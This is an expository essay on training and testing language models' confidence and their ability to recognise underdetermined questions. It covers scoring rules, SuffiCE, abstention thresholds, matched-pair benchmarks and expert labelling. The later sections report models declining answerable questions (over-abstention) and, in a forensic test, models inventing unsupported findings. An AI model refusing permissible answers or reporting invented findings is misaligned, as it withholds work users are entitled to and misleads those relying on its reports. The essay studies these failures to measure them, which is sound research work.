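To train a model to give accurate probabilities, developers need a score that is best when the probability is accurate. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't work. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a model that chooses between options, points out that a model gets the highest average reward under this scheme by putting all its probability on the most likely option. The model therefore learns which option to choose but not how likely that option is to be right.

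A scoring rule is strictly proper if stating the true probability gives a better expected score than stating anything else. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

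Only the first part depends on c, and it is smallest when c = p. If p is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 1 gives 0.30. Cross-entropy, another strictly proper rule, penalizes false certainty more heavily. Its penalty is −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one. If p is 0.7, the average penalty is 1.39 for stating 0.99, compared with 0.61 for stating 0.7.

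### Calibrated confidence that ignores the evidence

A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated even if the model ignores the evidence. For example, it could report 60% confidence for every mushroom photograph and be right 60% of the time. Suppose a model solves the shipping bill problem 90% of the time when the fee is given, and happens to guess the expected answer 10% of the time when the fee is missing. If the two versions are equally common, 50% confidence on both is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to ask for the fee.

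*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* splits the error in a way that exposes this problem. Take one problem with m versions that show different evidence, called evidence states. In state s, let c_s be the model's confidence and p_s its success rate, and write c̄ and p̄ for their averages over the states. Then

average of (c_s − p_s)² = (c̄ − p̄)² + (1/2m²) Σ [(c_t − c_s) − (p_t − p_s)]²,

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of states s and t. The first term is zero if the average confidence is right. The second is zero if confidence changes by exactly as much as success whenever the evidence changes. The proof uses the fact that an average of squared errors equals the square of the average error plus the variance, and that the variance is half the average squared difference between pairs.

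With two states, the second term is a quarter of the squared difference between the two changes. On the shipping bill, success rises by 0.8 when someone adds the fee. The table shows three models' errors.

| Confidence without fee | Confidence with fee | Error in the average | Error in the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

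The model in the first row has the right average and the largest total error. The one in the second row is slightly overconfident in both states, but its confidence rises by the correct amount.

### How SuffiCE works

SuffiCE, a training method from October 2026, aims to reduce both kinds of error:

1. The researchers make several evidence states for each problem. In a medical case, every state includes the patient's history, and most add some selection of the physical examination, imaging and other tests.
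2. The original model answers ten times in each state, and the share of correct answers becomes the target. Four correct answers out of ten give a target of 0.4.
3. A copy of the model reads the same evidence and must reply with one letter, A if the information is sufficient to answer correctly or S if it should seek more. Its confidence is the probability it gives to A, divided by the combined probability of A and S.
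4. Training uses cross-entropy to move this confidence toward the target.

Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the success rate. But the errors average out over many examples, and the expected cross-entropy is still lowest at the true rate.

The researchers tested four models on three sets of problems. MIMIC contains real emergency admissions, and the model must choose among four abdominal diseases. MedQA is adapted from medical licensing questions, and the model must name the diagnosis. MuSiQue contains questions that require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs.

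The table gives results for Qwen3.8-27B. "Rescaled" confidence is the untrained confidence adjusted with a two-parameter formula fitted to the same targets. This adjustment can correct confidence that is too high or too low overall, but it can't change the ranking of states. The change correlation measures how closely changes in confidence match changes in success when a problem gains evidence.

| Test set | Measure | Untrained | Rescaled | SuffiCE |
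|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Brier score | 0.127 | 0.099 | 0.080 |
| | Change correlation | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| MedQA | Brier score | 0.143 | 0.126 | 0.091 |
| | Change correlation | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| MuSiQue | Brier score | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.092 |
| | Change correlation | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.72 |

SuffiCE had the best Brier score, AUROC and change correlation for every model on every test set. The improvement in following the evidence was large on MuSiQue and much smaller on the medical cases. This may be partly because extra evidence often made little difference to success on MIMIC, leaving mostly sampling noise to predict.

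One MuSiQue question asks whom the first convert to Southeast Asia's most common religion appointed as arbitrator. One paragraph identifies the religion, a second the convert and a third the arbitrator. In versions that left out some of these paragraphs, the researchers added irrelevant ones so that the model couldn't use length to judge whether the evidence was sufficient. With only the first two relevant paragraphs, Qwen3.5-9B answered 6% of questions of this type correctly. Its average confidence in those answers fell from 0.71 before training to 0.16 afterwards.

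In a MedQA case, a newborn has Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder. Given the history and an X-ray, the same model named the disease in four of ten attempts, and training lowered its confidence from 0.99 to 0.51. With the decisive biopsy added, it named the disease in all ten attempts, and its confidence after training was 0.97. The trained confidence was still far from exact. With the history alone, it was 0.50, although the model named the disease in only two of ten attempts.

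Including incomplete evidence in training raised Qwen3.5-9B's change correlation on MuSiQue to 0.67, compared with 0.53 when the model was trained for equally long on complete evidence only. With only complete evidence, the model could learn which problems were hard, but not how a missing paragraph affects its chances of answering correctly.

Confidence should also stay the same when only the presentation changes. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) tested a different confidence measure and found it stable under at least 94% of paraphrases. Moving the evidence earlier in the prompt reduced that figure to as little as 71%.

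### Sufficient for whom?

SuffiCE measures sufficiency by the model's own success at answering. Irrelevant text therefore counts as sufficient if the model already knows the answer, and complete evidence counts as insufficient if the model can't follow the argument.

Two MuSiQue questions illustrate the second problem. One asks when the Dutch reached New Zealand and the other asks when the Republicans took control of the US Senate, though both refer to these names indirectly. On the first, Qwen3.5-9B received two of the three supporting paragraphs, neither of which gives the date. It never answered correctly, and its trained confidence was 0.16. On the second, it received all three paragraphs, answered correctly twice in ten attempts, and had a confidence of 0.19. The two confidence values are almost equal, although the model lacked necessary evidence only on the first question. On the second,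 it had the evidence but usually failed to use it correctly, so answering S, which stands for insufficient information, would be wrong.

Lucky guesses in training don't necessarily make a model overconfident. Suppose a model answers "lawnmower's mushroom" for every photograph of a small brown cap taken from above, and is right about 70% of the time. Its success rate on each photograph is either 1 or 0, depending on the species. But if the photographs look alike, the model can't distinguish the ones it gets right, so it learns a confidence of about 0.7 for all of them, which is also what a competent reader of the photographs would say. The luck wouldn't average out if there were only a few such photographs, or if the model had memorized some of them.

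Someone deciding whether to rely on this model's next answer doesn't need to know whether a correct date came from the paragraph or from memory, but the source matters when the answer is supposed to report what the evidence shows. Some chest X-ray models answer questions without using the image, and SuffiCE would label a blank scan sufficient if such a model usually guessed correctly. A doctor who ordered the scan to check a suspicion would then receive an answer that repeats the suspicion as if the scan had confirmed it.

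### Giving a less precise answer

A model that is unsure of an exact answer may still be confident in a broader one, just as a mycologist may be sure of a mushroom's genus but not its species. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained four models to give broader answers when they were less confident, using questions about when and where well-known people were born and died.

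They asked each model every question 20 times and looked for the most precise answer that at least 16 replies agreed on. If the replies gave different days in 1879, the training answer was "1879". If no answer reached 16, the training answer was usually "I don't know". They then trained the models on these examples, along with a small number of questions on other subjects.

Ellinger and Groh used a graded score to test the models, though not as a training reward. A wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0. A correct date scores

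log(1,000/w) / log(365,000),

where w is the length in years of the period it names. The exact day therefore scores 1, the year 0.54 and the century 0.18. Suppose a model is 95% sure of the year. Giving the year then has an expected score of 0.95 × 0.54 − 0.05, or about 0.46, so naming the day is better only if the model is more than about 73% sure of it.

The table shows average scores on dates. For the middle column, the researchers shortened the original answers to a single level of precision, choosing the level that gave each model the best test score.

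| Model | Original | Best single level | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Ministral and Qwen did better than they would have by always giving the year, which suggests that they learned when to be precise. Gemma, the largest model, would have done better by always giving the year. On places, training improved the three smaller models' scores and slightly lowered Gemma's.

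Agreement among replies measures only how consistent a model is. All 20 of Gemma's replies gave 1898 as the chemist Harold Urey's birth year, as did the trained model, but Urey was born in 1893. Every question also had a recorded answer, which the models had to recall. A reader who gets the reply "1879" therefore can't tell whether the exact day is unknown to historians or only to the model.

### Whether models act on their confidence

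A better confidence number is useful only if something acts on it. Two studies from 2026 seem to reach different conclusions about whether models act on their own confidence.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options and recorded their confidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. The fitted threshold, the confidence at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain, was about 77%.

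The researchers steered Gemma 3 27B toward high or low confidence to test whether confidence has a causal effect on abstention. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly toward low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly toward high confidence. The researchers attribute about two-thirds of the effect to confidence shifting from abstaining to the real options.

The steering result is a little less direct than it sounds, because the researchers found the steering direction by comparing cases by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and the probability it gave to abstaining. Steering may therefore have acted partly on the tendency to abstain itself. Their measure of the shift in confidence also includes the probability of abstaining, which is very close to the outcome the measure is meant to explain.

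*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes RiskEval, a test in which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. Under Chow's rule, a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 99% when λ is 100. The researchers raised the penalty from 0.1 to 100 for ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The models' abstention rates and stated confidence hardly changed, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

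The researchers also applied Chow's rule outside the model, using each model's stated confidence. The table shows average scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, for penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided the scores by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Model decides | Outside threshold decides |
|---|---|---|---|
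| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |

The outside threshold helped a lot, but a system that never answered would score 0 and beat all three. Much of the gain probably came from answering fewer questions rather than from choosing well which ones to answer.

The two findings are compatible if a model declines questions when its confidence falls below a roughly fixed threshold. The penalty then has little effect on how many questions it declines. GPT-4o's threshold of 77% would be right for a penalty of about 3.3, but too high for a penalty of 1 and far too low for a penalty of 100.

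That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o did abstain more often when Kumaran and colleagues told it to use a higher threshold, though it followed the instruction loosely. With a stated threshold of 46%, it still abstained half the time when its confidence was 80%. A stated threshold may be easier for models to follow than one they have to work out from a penalty, but the wording of the prompt matters too. The instruction that worked for GPT-4o produced few abstentions in Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best.

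Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models to separate the effect of limiting the reply options from the effect of the stated confidence threshold. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% on average. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that an answer was correct, so better confidence estimates alone wouldn't have fixed their decisions. Larger models may do better, as GPT-4o did.

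### Whether confidence makes the verdict unnecessary

If models don't reliably apply a threshold, developers can apply it for them. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this with training Qwen3-14B to abstain by reinforcement learning, which gave no consistent gain. They then trained a separate copy of the model to estimate whether an answer was correct, and showed the answer only if the estimate passed a threshold. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, this system answered 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong. With the original model's own calibrated confidence, 20.2% of questions were answered, and 23.0% of the answers were wrong. The separate estimator therefore allowed about 11 more right answers per 100 questions and no more wrong ones.

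Thresholds don't transfer well to new questions, though. When Terven and colleagues tested their system on another set of factual questions without adjusting it, it scored worse than it would have by never answering. SuffiCE has a similar weakness. After training on MedQA, Qwen3.5-9B ranked the MIMIC cases better than before, but its confidence was too low and its Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167.

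In a familiar domain, then, a single well-trained confidence score and an external threshold may be enough to decide whether to show an answer. This partly supports the decision theorist's view that a good probability makes a separate verdict unnecessary. But a low score still doesn't show which remedy is needed, as with the two MuSiQue questions.

A small model could learn to estimate both its own success rate and that of a much stronger reader. It should pass the question to the stronger reader if the estimates were 0.2 and 0.95, but look for more evidence if they were 0.2 and 0.25. SuffiCE trained a similar predictor, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that estimated how often a different model, Kimi K2.6, would answer correctly. Its Brier scores were at least as good as those of Kimi's own trained estimates on all three test sets.

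The second estimate would approximate M\*(E), the competent reader's highest probability, as long as the stronger reader had not memorized the answers. It can then be compared with a standard of proof to decide whether the verdict is "cannot be determined." Confidence training may therefore be a good way to produce the verdict, but a single confidence number doesn't replace it.

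## How to test whether a model has the skill

A model that often says "cannot be determined" may be recognizing gaps in the evidence, or it may say this whenever a question looks difficult. To tell which, a tester also needs settled questions that look just like the underdetermined ones.

### Matched pairs of questions

The clearest test items are two versions of the same question, one of which omits a fact needed to answer it. If a model answers "110 pounds" when the shipping bill lists the handling fee and "cannot be determined" when it doesn't, the missing fee must be why the answer changed.

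One version of a mushroom question could show the cap and a microscope image of the spores. The other would replace the spore image with a second view of the cap, so that the model can't tell the versions apart by counting images. A control version could keep the spore image and change something irrelevant, to catch models that become cautious whenever anything changes.

In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) made matched versions of 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives 6 to 38 examples in an unfamiliar language with English translations. Solvers work out the rules and use them to translate new sentences.

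The researchers gave each example a Question Damage Score, which is the number of questions that need a word found only in that example. A question needs a word if the word appears in the question or its official answer. They call a puzzle fragile if at least one of its examples scores above zero, and 46 of the puzzles were fragile. The other seven were robust, meaning that deleting any single example removed no needed word.

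They then made two altered versions of each puzzle, one with a randomly chosen example removed and one with the highest-scoring example removed. They told three models to use only the examples given and to reply "N/A" to any question they couldn't answer. The table counts the puzzles on which a model abstained or gave no output. The last two columns exclude puzzles on which the model also abstained or gave no output in the original version.

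| Model | All altered puzzles (106) | New after random deletion (53) | New after targeted deletion (53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 10 | 11 |

Claude abstained most often, but it did so almost as often after a random deletion as after a targeted one. Random deletions sometimes remove needed words too, which should narrow the gap between the two conditions, but this is still little evidence that Claude was tracking the missing information.

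On the puzzles it attempted, Gemini's average score fell only slightly, from 74.7% with all the examples to 70.4% after targeted deletion. The drop was small partly because a deletion leaves most of a puzzle's questions intact, so a better test would score each question separately.

Gemini also judged whether each altered puzzle was still solvable, given the original puzzle and answers. After targeted deletion, it judged 33 of the 46 fragile puzzles and one of the seven robust ones unsolvable. Yet for 21 of the 53 puzzles, it scored at least as high on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90%. The puzzles are public, so it may have memorized some answers. A tester can reduce this problem by writing new items.

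The models may also have made reasonable inferences. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient language related to Sanskrit, only one example contains *hoti*, "is". Majmudar and Filatova consider two questions unanswerable without that example. But one of them asks for a translation of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*, and the puzzle supplies the words for king, village and god. The other examples show that *-o* marks a subject, so "The king is the god of the village" is a natural guess. A solver can then use the same meaning of *hoti* in the other question. "Becomes" would also fit, so the question is strictly open, but a linguist might still think "is" much more likely.

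The Question Damage Score is useful for finding candidate deletions, but it doesn't prove that a question is open. It can also miss examples that matter for grammar rather than vocabulary.

Testers should vary what they remove. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* introduces the Missing-Premise Benchmark, which uses six kinds of alteration. Several models did better when a number was missing than when a condition covered fewer cases, a difference that a single average would hide.

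### Checking for clues in the wording

A model might recognize underdetermined questions by their style. To check for this, a tester can train a simple classifier on the questions without the evidence. Its AUROC should be close to 0.5. On the SelfAware questions that Wagner used, a classifier given only word counts reached 0.87.

If both versions of a pair use the same question, a classifier given only the question can't beat chance. But the evidence may contain clues, such as an awkward sentence where someone removed a number. The tester should also check whether a classifier can beat chance using only the length and vocabulary of the evidence.

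Tests with images also need a control without the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, a medical model that received only the text of yes-or-no questions scored 55.3%, higher than two systems that had the X-rays.

### Labels from a solver

For logic and mathematics, a program called a solver can often prove whether a question is open:

1. The solver finds a situation that satisfies all the stated conditions and records its answer. If no such situation exists, the conditions contradict each other.
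2. The tester adds the condition that the answer must be different, and the solver searches again.
3. If the solver finds another situation, the two together prove that the question is open. If it proves that there is none, the question is settled.

For the incomplete shipping bill, the solver might first find a fee of 35 pounds, which makes each share 100. When it has to find a different share, it might return a fee of 85 pounds and a share of 110. If the solver runs out of time, the tester should discard the item, because failing to find a second situation doesn't prove that there is none.

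A problem with several solutions leaves a question open only if those solutions give different answers to it. For example, the shopper who spent $10 on apples and oranges could have bought several combinations, but all of them include an even number of apples, so the evidence settles whether that number is even. *BeyondBench* (2025) uses a solver to count the solutions to each problem and, when there are several, accepts any of them. Accepting any solution is fair in a test of problem-solving, but in a test of this skill it would reward a guess.

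Researchers can also use solvers to help write the questions. For one part of QuestBench, Li and colleagues used rules about an imaginary person called Alice, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn." They searched for one set of facts that would prove a claim about Alice and another that would disprove it, then withheld a fact that the result depended on. The missing fact is also the correct answer when a model has to choose what to ask.

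### Labels from experts

No solver can list every mushroom that could match a photograph, so experts have to judge whether the photograph is enough to identify the mushroom. They should see exactly what the model will see, and the tester should state how specific and how certain the identification must be.

Experts may apply different standards even when working from written definitions. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked two oncologists to assess 50 invented lung-cancer cases, each with a proposed drug. In ten cases, the researchers had left out information they considered critical, such as the stage of the disease or earlier treatment. One oncologist labeled all ten "insufficient information", but the other gave only one that label. In seven of their 16 disagreements, one doctor required the missing details and the other accepted the genetic evidence. The oncologists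 seem to have differed mainly over how much evidence a recommendation needs.

Specialist knowledge can also be a problem. Majmudar and Filatova decided against expert labels partly because linguists who already know a language can't easily tell what they would have concluded from the puzzle alone. For the mushroom test, the panel should use its knowledge of fungi, but it shouldn't be told where the specimen was found unless the model is given that information too.

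### What later evidence can show

DNA or a follow-up scan may eventually reveal the true answer, but that doesn't show that the original evidence was enough to settle the question. *FungiTastic*, for example, includes a set of test specimens with DNA sequences. Suppose DNA shows that a mushroom photographed from above was a lawnmower's mushroom. If a *Conocybe* could have looked the same, the photograph still wasn't enough to identify it. A person who declined to name the species wasn't wrong, because naming it correctly from the photograph took some luck.

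Results from many similar cases are more informative. Suppose experts can't tell 100 photographs apart, and DNA tests later show that 70 are of lawnmower's mushrooms and 30 are of *Conocybe*. Photographs like these don't settle the species if the standard is much above 70% confidence. Two photographs that look alike but show different species play the same role as the solver's two situations.

It takes far more cases to show that evidence is sufficient than to show that it is insufficient. To support a standard of 99.9% accuracy, experts would have to identify about 3,000 mushrooms without a mistake, because experts with an error rate of 0.1% would still do that 5% of the time.

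Later evidence can also show that a panel was overconfident. If every expert names the same species and DNA contradicts them, either they misread the photograph or it didn't contain enough information to identify the species. The experts should record their judgments before they learn the DNA result, because afterwards they could easily believe that the photograph had shown the answer all along.

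### When the experts disagree

Test makers often remove disputed items. *Aloe-Vision* (2026), for example, dropped three medical questions that at least two experts had marked as ambiguous. Removing badly worded questions makes sense, but a test of underdetermination needs some items where the evidence supports more than one answer.

Another option is to settle on one label. In *ER-Reason* (2025), a test based on emergency-room cases, a third physician resolves disagreements between two others. A majority vote also produces one label, but *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that it hides the disagreement. The paper recommends soft labels, which record how the experts split. If three of five experts call a photograph sufficient, another similar expert would agree with the majority only about 60% of the time. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*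 (2026) argues that when labels are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone choosing at random.

Disagreement about an answer doesn't by itself show that a question is open. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, measured how often physicians disagreed about whether chatbots' medical replies met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user's request had missing context or ambiguous wording. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, almost the same as the 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Doctors can evidently agree on what makes a good reply to a question that medicine hasn't settled. The tester should therefore ask the panel directly whether the evidence is sufficient.

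The tester could reasonably ask five experts, independently, whether the evidence for each item is sufficient, and base the main score on items where at least four agree. For the remaining items, the tester could ask the model to predict what share of the experts would call the evidence sufficient, and report those results separately.

Medical schools already use a related method called script concordance testing, which presents students with uncertain cases. Students score points for agreeing with a panel of experts, as Fournier, Demeester and Charlin explain in *Script Concordance Tests* (2008). Under a common scoring rule, the panel's most popular answer earns full credit, and an answer that half as many experts chose earns half. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* presents 750 such questions for language models. The scoring reflects disagreement among the experts, but it can penalize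 a model for being right when most of the panel is wrong. Weller and Morris made the same objection to majority votes in forensic comparison.

### Scoring three models

Suppose a test has 100 settled and 100 underdetermined questions. Three versions of a model take it, and each would get 90 of the settled questions right if it had to answer them all. One version always answers, another always says "cannot be determined", and the third tries to tell the two kinds of question apart.

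| Reply | Always answers | Always "cannot be determined" | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Settled questions** | | | |
| Right answer | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| Wrong answer | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| "Cannot be determined" | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| **Underdetermined questions** | | | |
| Definite answer | 100 | 0 | 15 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| "Cannot be determined" | 0 | 100 | 80 |

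As in UA-Bench, "I don't know" is separate from the verdict. The labels also record whether the evidence is sufficient, so a "cannot be determined" verdict can be wrong. In forensics, whether an inconclusive finding can be wrong is disputed. The next table gives the main measures.

| Measure | Always answers | Always "cannot be determined" | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers and true verdicts | 45% | 50% | 80.5% |
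| Precision of the verdict | Undefined | 50% | 89% |
| Recall of the verdict | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| False verdicts on settled questions | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Over-abstention | 0% | 90% | 9% |
| Likelihood ratio of the verdict | Undefined | 1 | 8 |

Over-abstention counts only questions that the model could have answered. The discriminating version declined to answer 15 settled questions, and it would have got nine of them right if the tester had insisted on an answer. It was sensible not to answer the other six, but it was still false to say "cannot be determined" about any of them.

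Unlike precision, the likelihood ratio (here 80% divided by 10%, or 8) doesn't depend on how many of the test questions are underdetermined. If only one in ten of users' questions is underdetermined, the verdict raises the odds that a question is underdetermined from 1:9 to 8:9, so the verdict is true only 47% of the time. The ratio of 8 is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 15, because it is based on ten false verdicts.

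If the questions form matched pairs, the tester can count how often the model gets both questions in a pair right, as Hasanov and colleagues did. The two model versions that always give the same kind of reply score zero. The discriminating model version scores between 61 and 80 out of 100, depending on how its mistakes fall across the pairs. It also helps to look separately at pairs where the model solved the settled question. In the other pairs, it may have declined the unsettled question only because the whole problem was too hard. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) includes such a comparison.

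### Why one total is not enough

Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, tested 13 models on 614 questions about written radiology reports. Physicians wrote the questions from the referral without seeing the report, so 154 of the questions had no answer in the reports. The usual overall score gives partial credit for matching some of the words in the correct answer and full credit for correctly declining to answer. The table shows five of the models, with likelihood ratios calculated from the published rates.

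| Model | Overall score | Answered unanswerable questions | Declined answerable questions | Likelihood ratio of declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.748 | 12.3% | 10.0% | 8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.717 | 11.7% | 12.8% | 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.714 | 16.2% | 5.7% | 14.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.710 | 22.7% | 6.1% | 12.7 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.588 | 18.2% | 20.2% | 4.0 |

Sonnet 4.5 and Maverick have nearly the same overall score, but Maverick answered about twice as many unanswerable questions, and Sonnet declined about twice as many answerable ones. A refusal from Maverick is stronger evidence that the report contains no answer than a refusal from Sonnet.

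Sinha and McDonald also added an example of an unanswerable question to a prompt that already contained answerable ones. With this change, the 13 models together gave 55 fewer false answers, but they also withdrew 272 answers to answerable questions. About three-quarters of the withdrawn answers had scored at least 0.5 out of 1. A test that measured only recall would have shown an improvement.

Scoring must also distinguish a verdict that the evidence is insufficient from other cautious replies. One safety measure in OpenMTB-Audit gives credit for any label except "supported" when critical information is missing. With one prompt, GPT-4o earned this credit in 80% of such cases, but it chose "insufficient information" in only 37%. In the other credited cases, it typically criticized the treatment instead of reporting the missing information.

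### Asking for two situations

A model may reach the correct verdict by guessing, so the tester can ask it to describe two situations that fit the evidence but give different answers, and to name an observation that would show which one is true. For the incomplete shipping bill, the model could give fees of 35 and 85 pounds and ask for the actual fee.

A program can check this reply by putting each fee into the problem and confirming that the answers differ. A solver can then check that the problem has only one answer once the fee is known. This test is hard to cheat, though a model could pass it just by looking for quantities with no stated value.

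For mushrooms on a birch stump photographed from above, a good reply would name the sheathed woodtuft and the funeral bell and suggest measuring the spores. It should also predict small, smooth spores for the woodtuft and larger, warty ones for the funeral bell. Experts can check whether both species fit the photograph and whether the predictions are correct.

A model could pass this test by memorizing the pair and repeating it for every clump of brown mushrooms. The matched version with a spore slide would detect this. If the slide shows small, smooth spores, the funeral bell no longer fits the evidence, so a model that still gives the pair would be wrong.

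A model could also invent a far-fetched situation, such as a prankster swapping the slide. That possibility makes the question underdetermined under the strict definition, but not under a realistic standard of proof. The experts should judge whether the alternatives are together likely enough to keep the best answer from meeting that standard.

"Ask an expert" and "test the DNA" are also easy replies. A DNA test may well identify the species, but a model can suggest that test for any mushroom. A stock answer is less likely to pass if the question asks for the simplest observation that would settle the matter, along with its predicted results.

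Choosing the right observation is a separate skill from solving the complete problem. On QuestBench in 2025, leading models chose the right question more than 80% of the time in school mathematics but less than 50% of the time in logic and planning, even though they could often solve the complete versions of those problems.

Testers can also supply the information that the model asks for. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, using problems that could have several missing facts. They scored "final sufficiency", which is whether the information the model obtained leaves only one possible answer, regardless of the answer it gives. This matters because a model can guess correctly without enough information. On an older medical test, a 30-billion-parameter model was right in roughly 60% to 70% of cases from the incomplete initial information alone.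 Huang and colleagues used several versions of each problem with the same starting information but different hidden answers, so always guessing the most likely answer wouldn't work.

The models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, often stopped asking questions too soon. In logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated how many facts were missing about four times as often as they overestimated it.

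The tester should score the explanation and the final reply separately. In the study of impossible engineering problems, Claude Opus 4.8 identified the flaw in eight of the problems it failed, but still gave numbers for an impossible state in five of them. A verdict can also be correct when the explanation is poor, because a model may fail to construct a second situation even when one exists.

### Existing tests in expert fields

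No published test appears to score language models against expert judgments of whether mushroom photographs, radiology images or forensic samples are enough to answer a question. The closest tests each lack part of this design.

Mushroom tests mostly check whether a model names the right species. The company Quesma tested current chatbots on 1,040 photographs of 55 species from FungiTastic. In its earlier test, the prompt required five Latin names and nothing else, so the models couldn't say that a photograph was insufficient. *RealBirdID* tests this skill more directly, but with birds. It includes photographs that don't show enough to identify the species, labeled with reasons such as "requires vocalization" or "view obstructed", alongside answerable photographs from the same genus. Models were generally poor at giving the correct reason even when they abstained.

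In radiology, Sinha and McDonald's test uses physicians' labels for written reports, not scans. For *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (2026), three reviewers judged whether 200 medical images were enough to answer the accompanying questions. A majority said yes for 97.5% of the images, so at most five could serve as examples of insufficient images.

The closest forensic test uses phone data. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave three models a case in which the evidence supported no reportable facts. The models still made 65 claims, of which 38 were unsupported and one contradicted the evidence. This tests whether models invent findings, but not whether they can judge if two cartridge cases have enough marks to compare.

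Specialists already record some of the judgments that a better test would need. iNaturalist users vote on whether anyone could improve an identification from the evidence posted, and radiologists use LR-NC when poor images prevent them from categorizing a spot in the liver. If a repeat scan then shows the same spot clearly, the two scans form a natural matched pair. A panel would still have to check that the new scan is sufficient to categorize the spot and that the spot hasn't changed.
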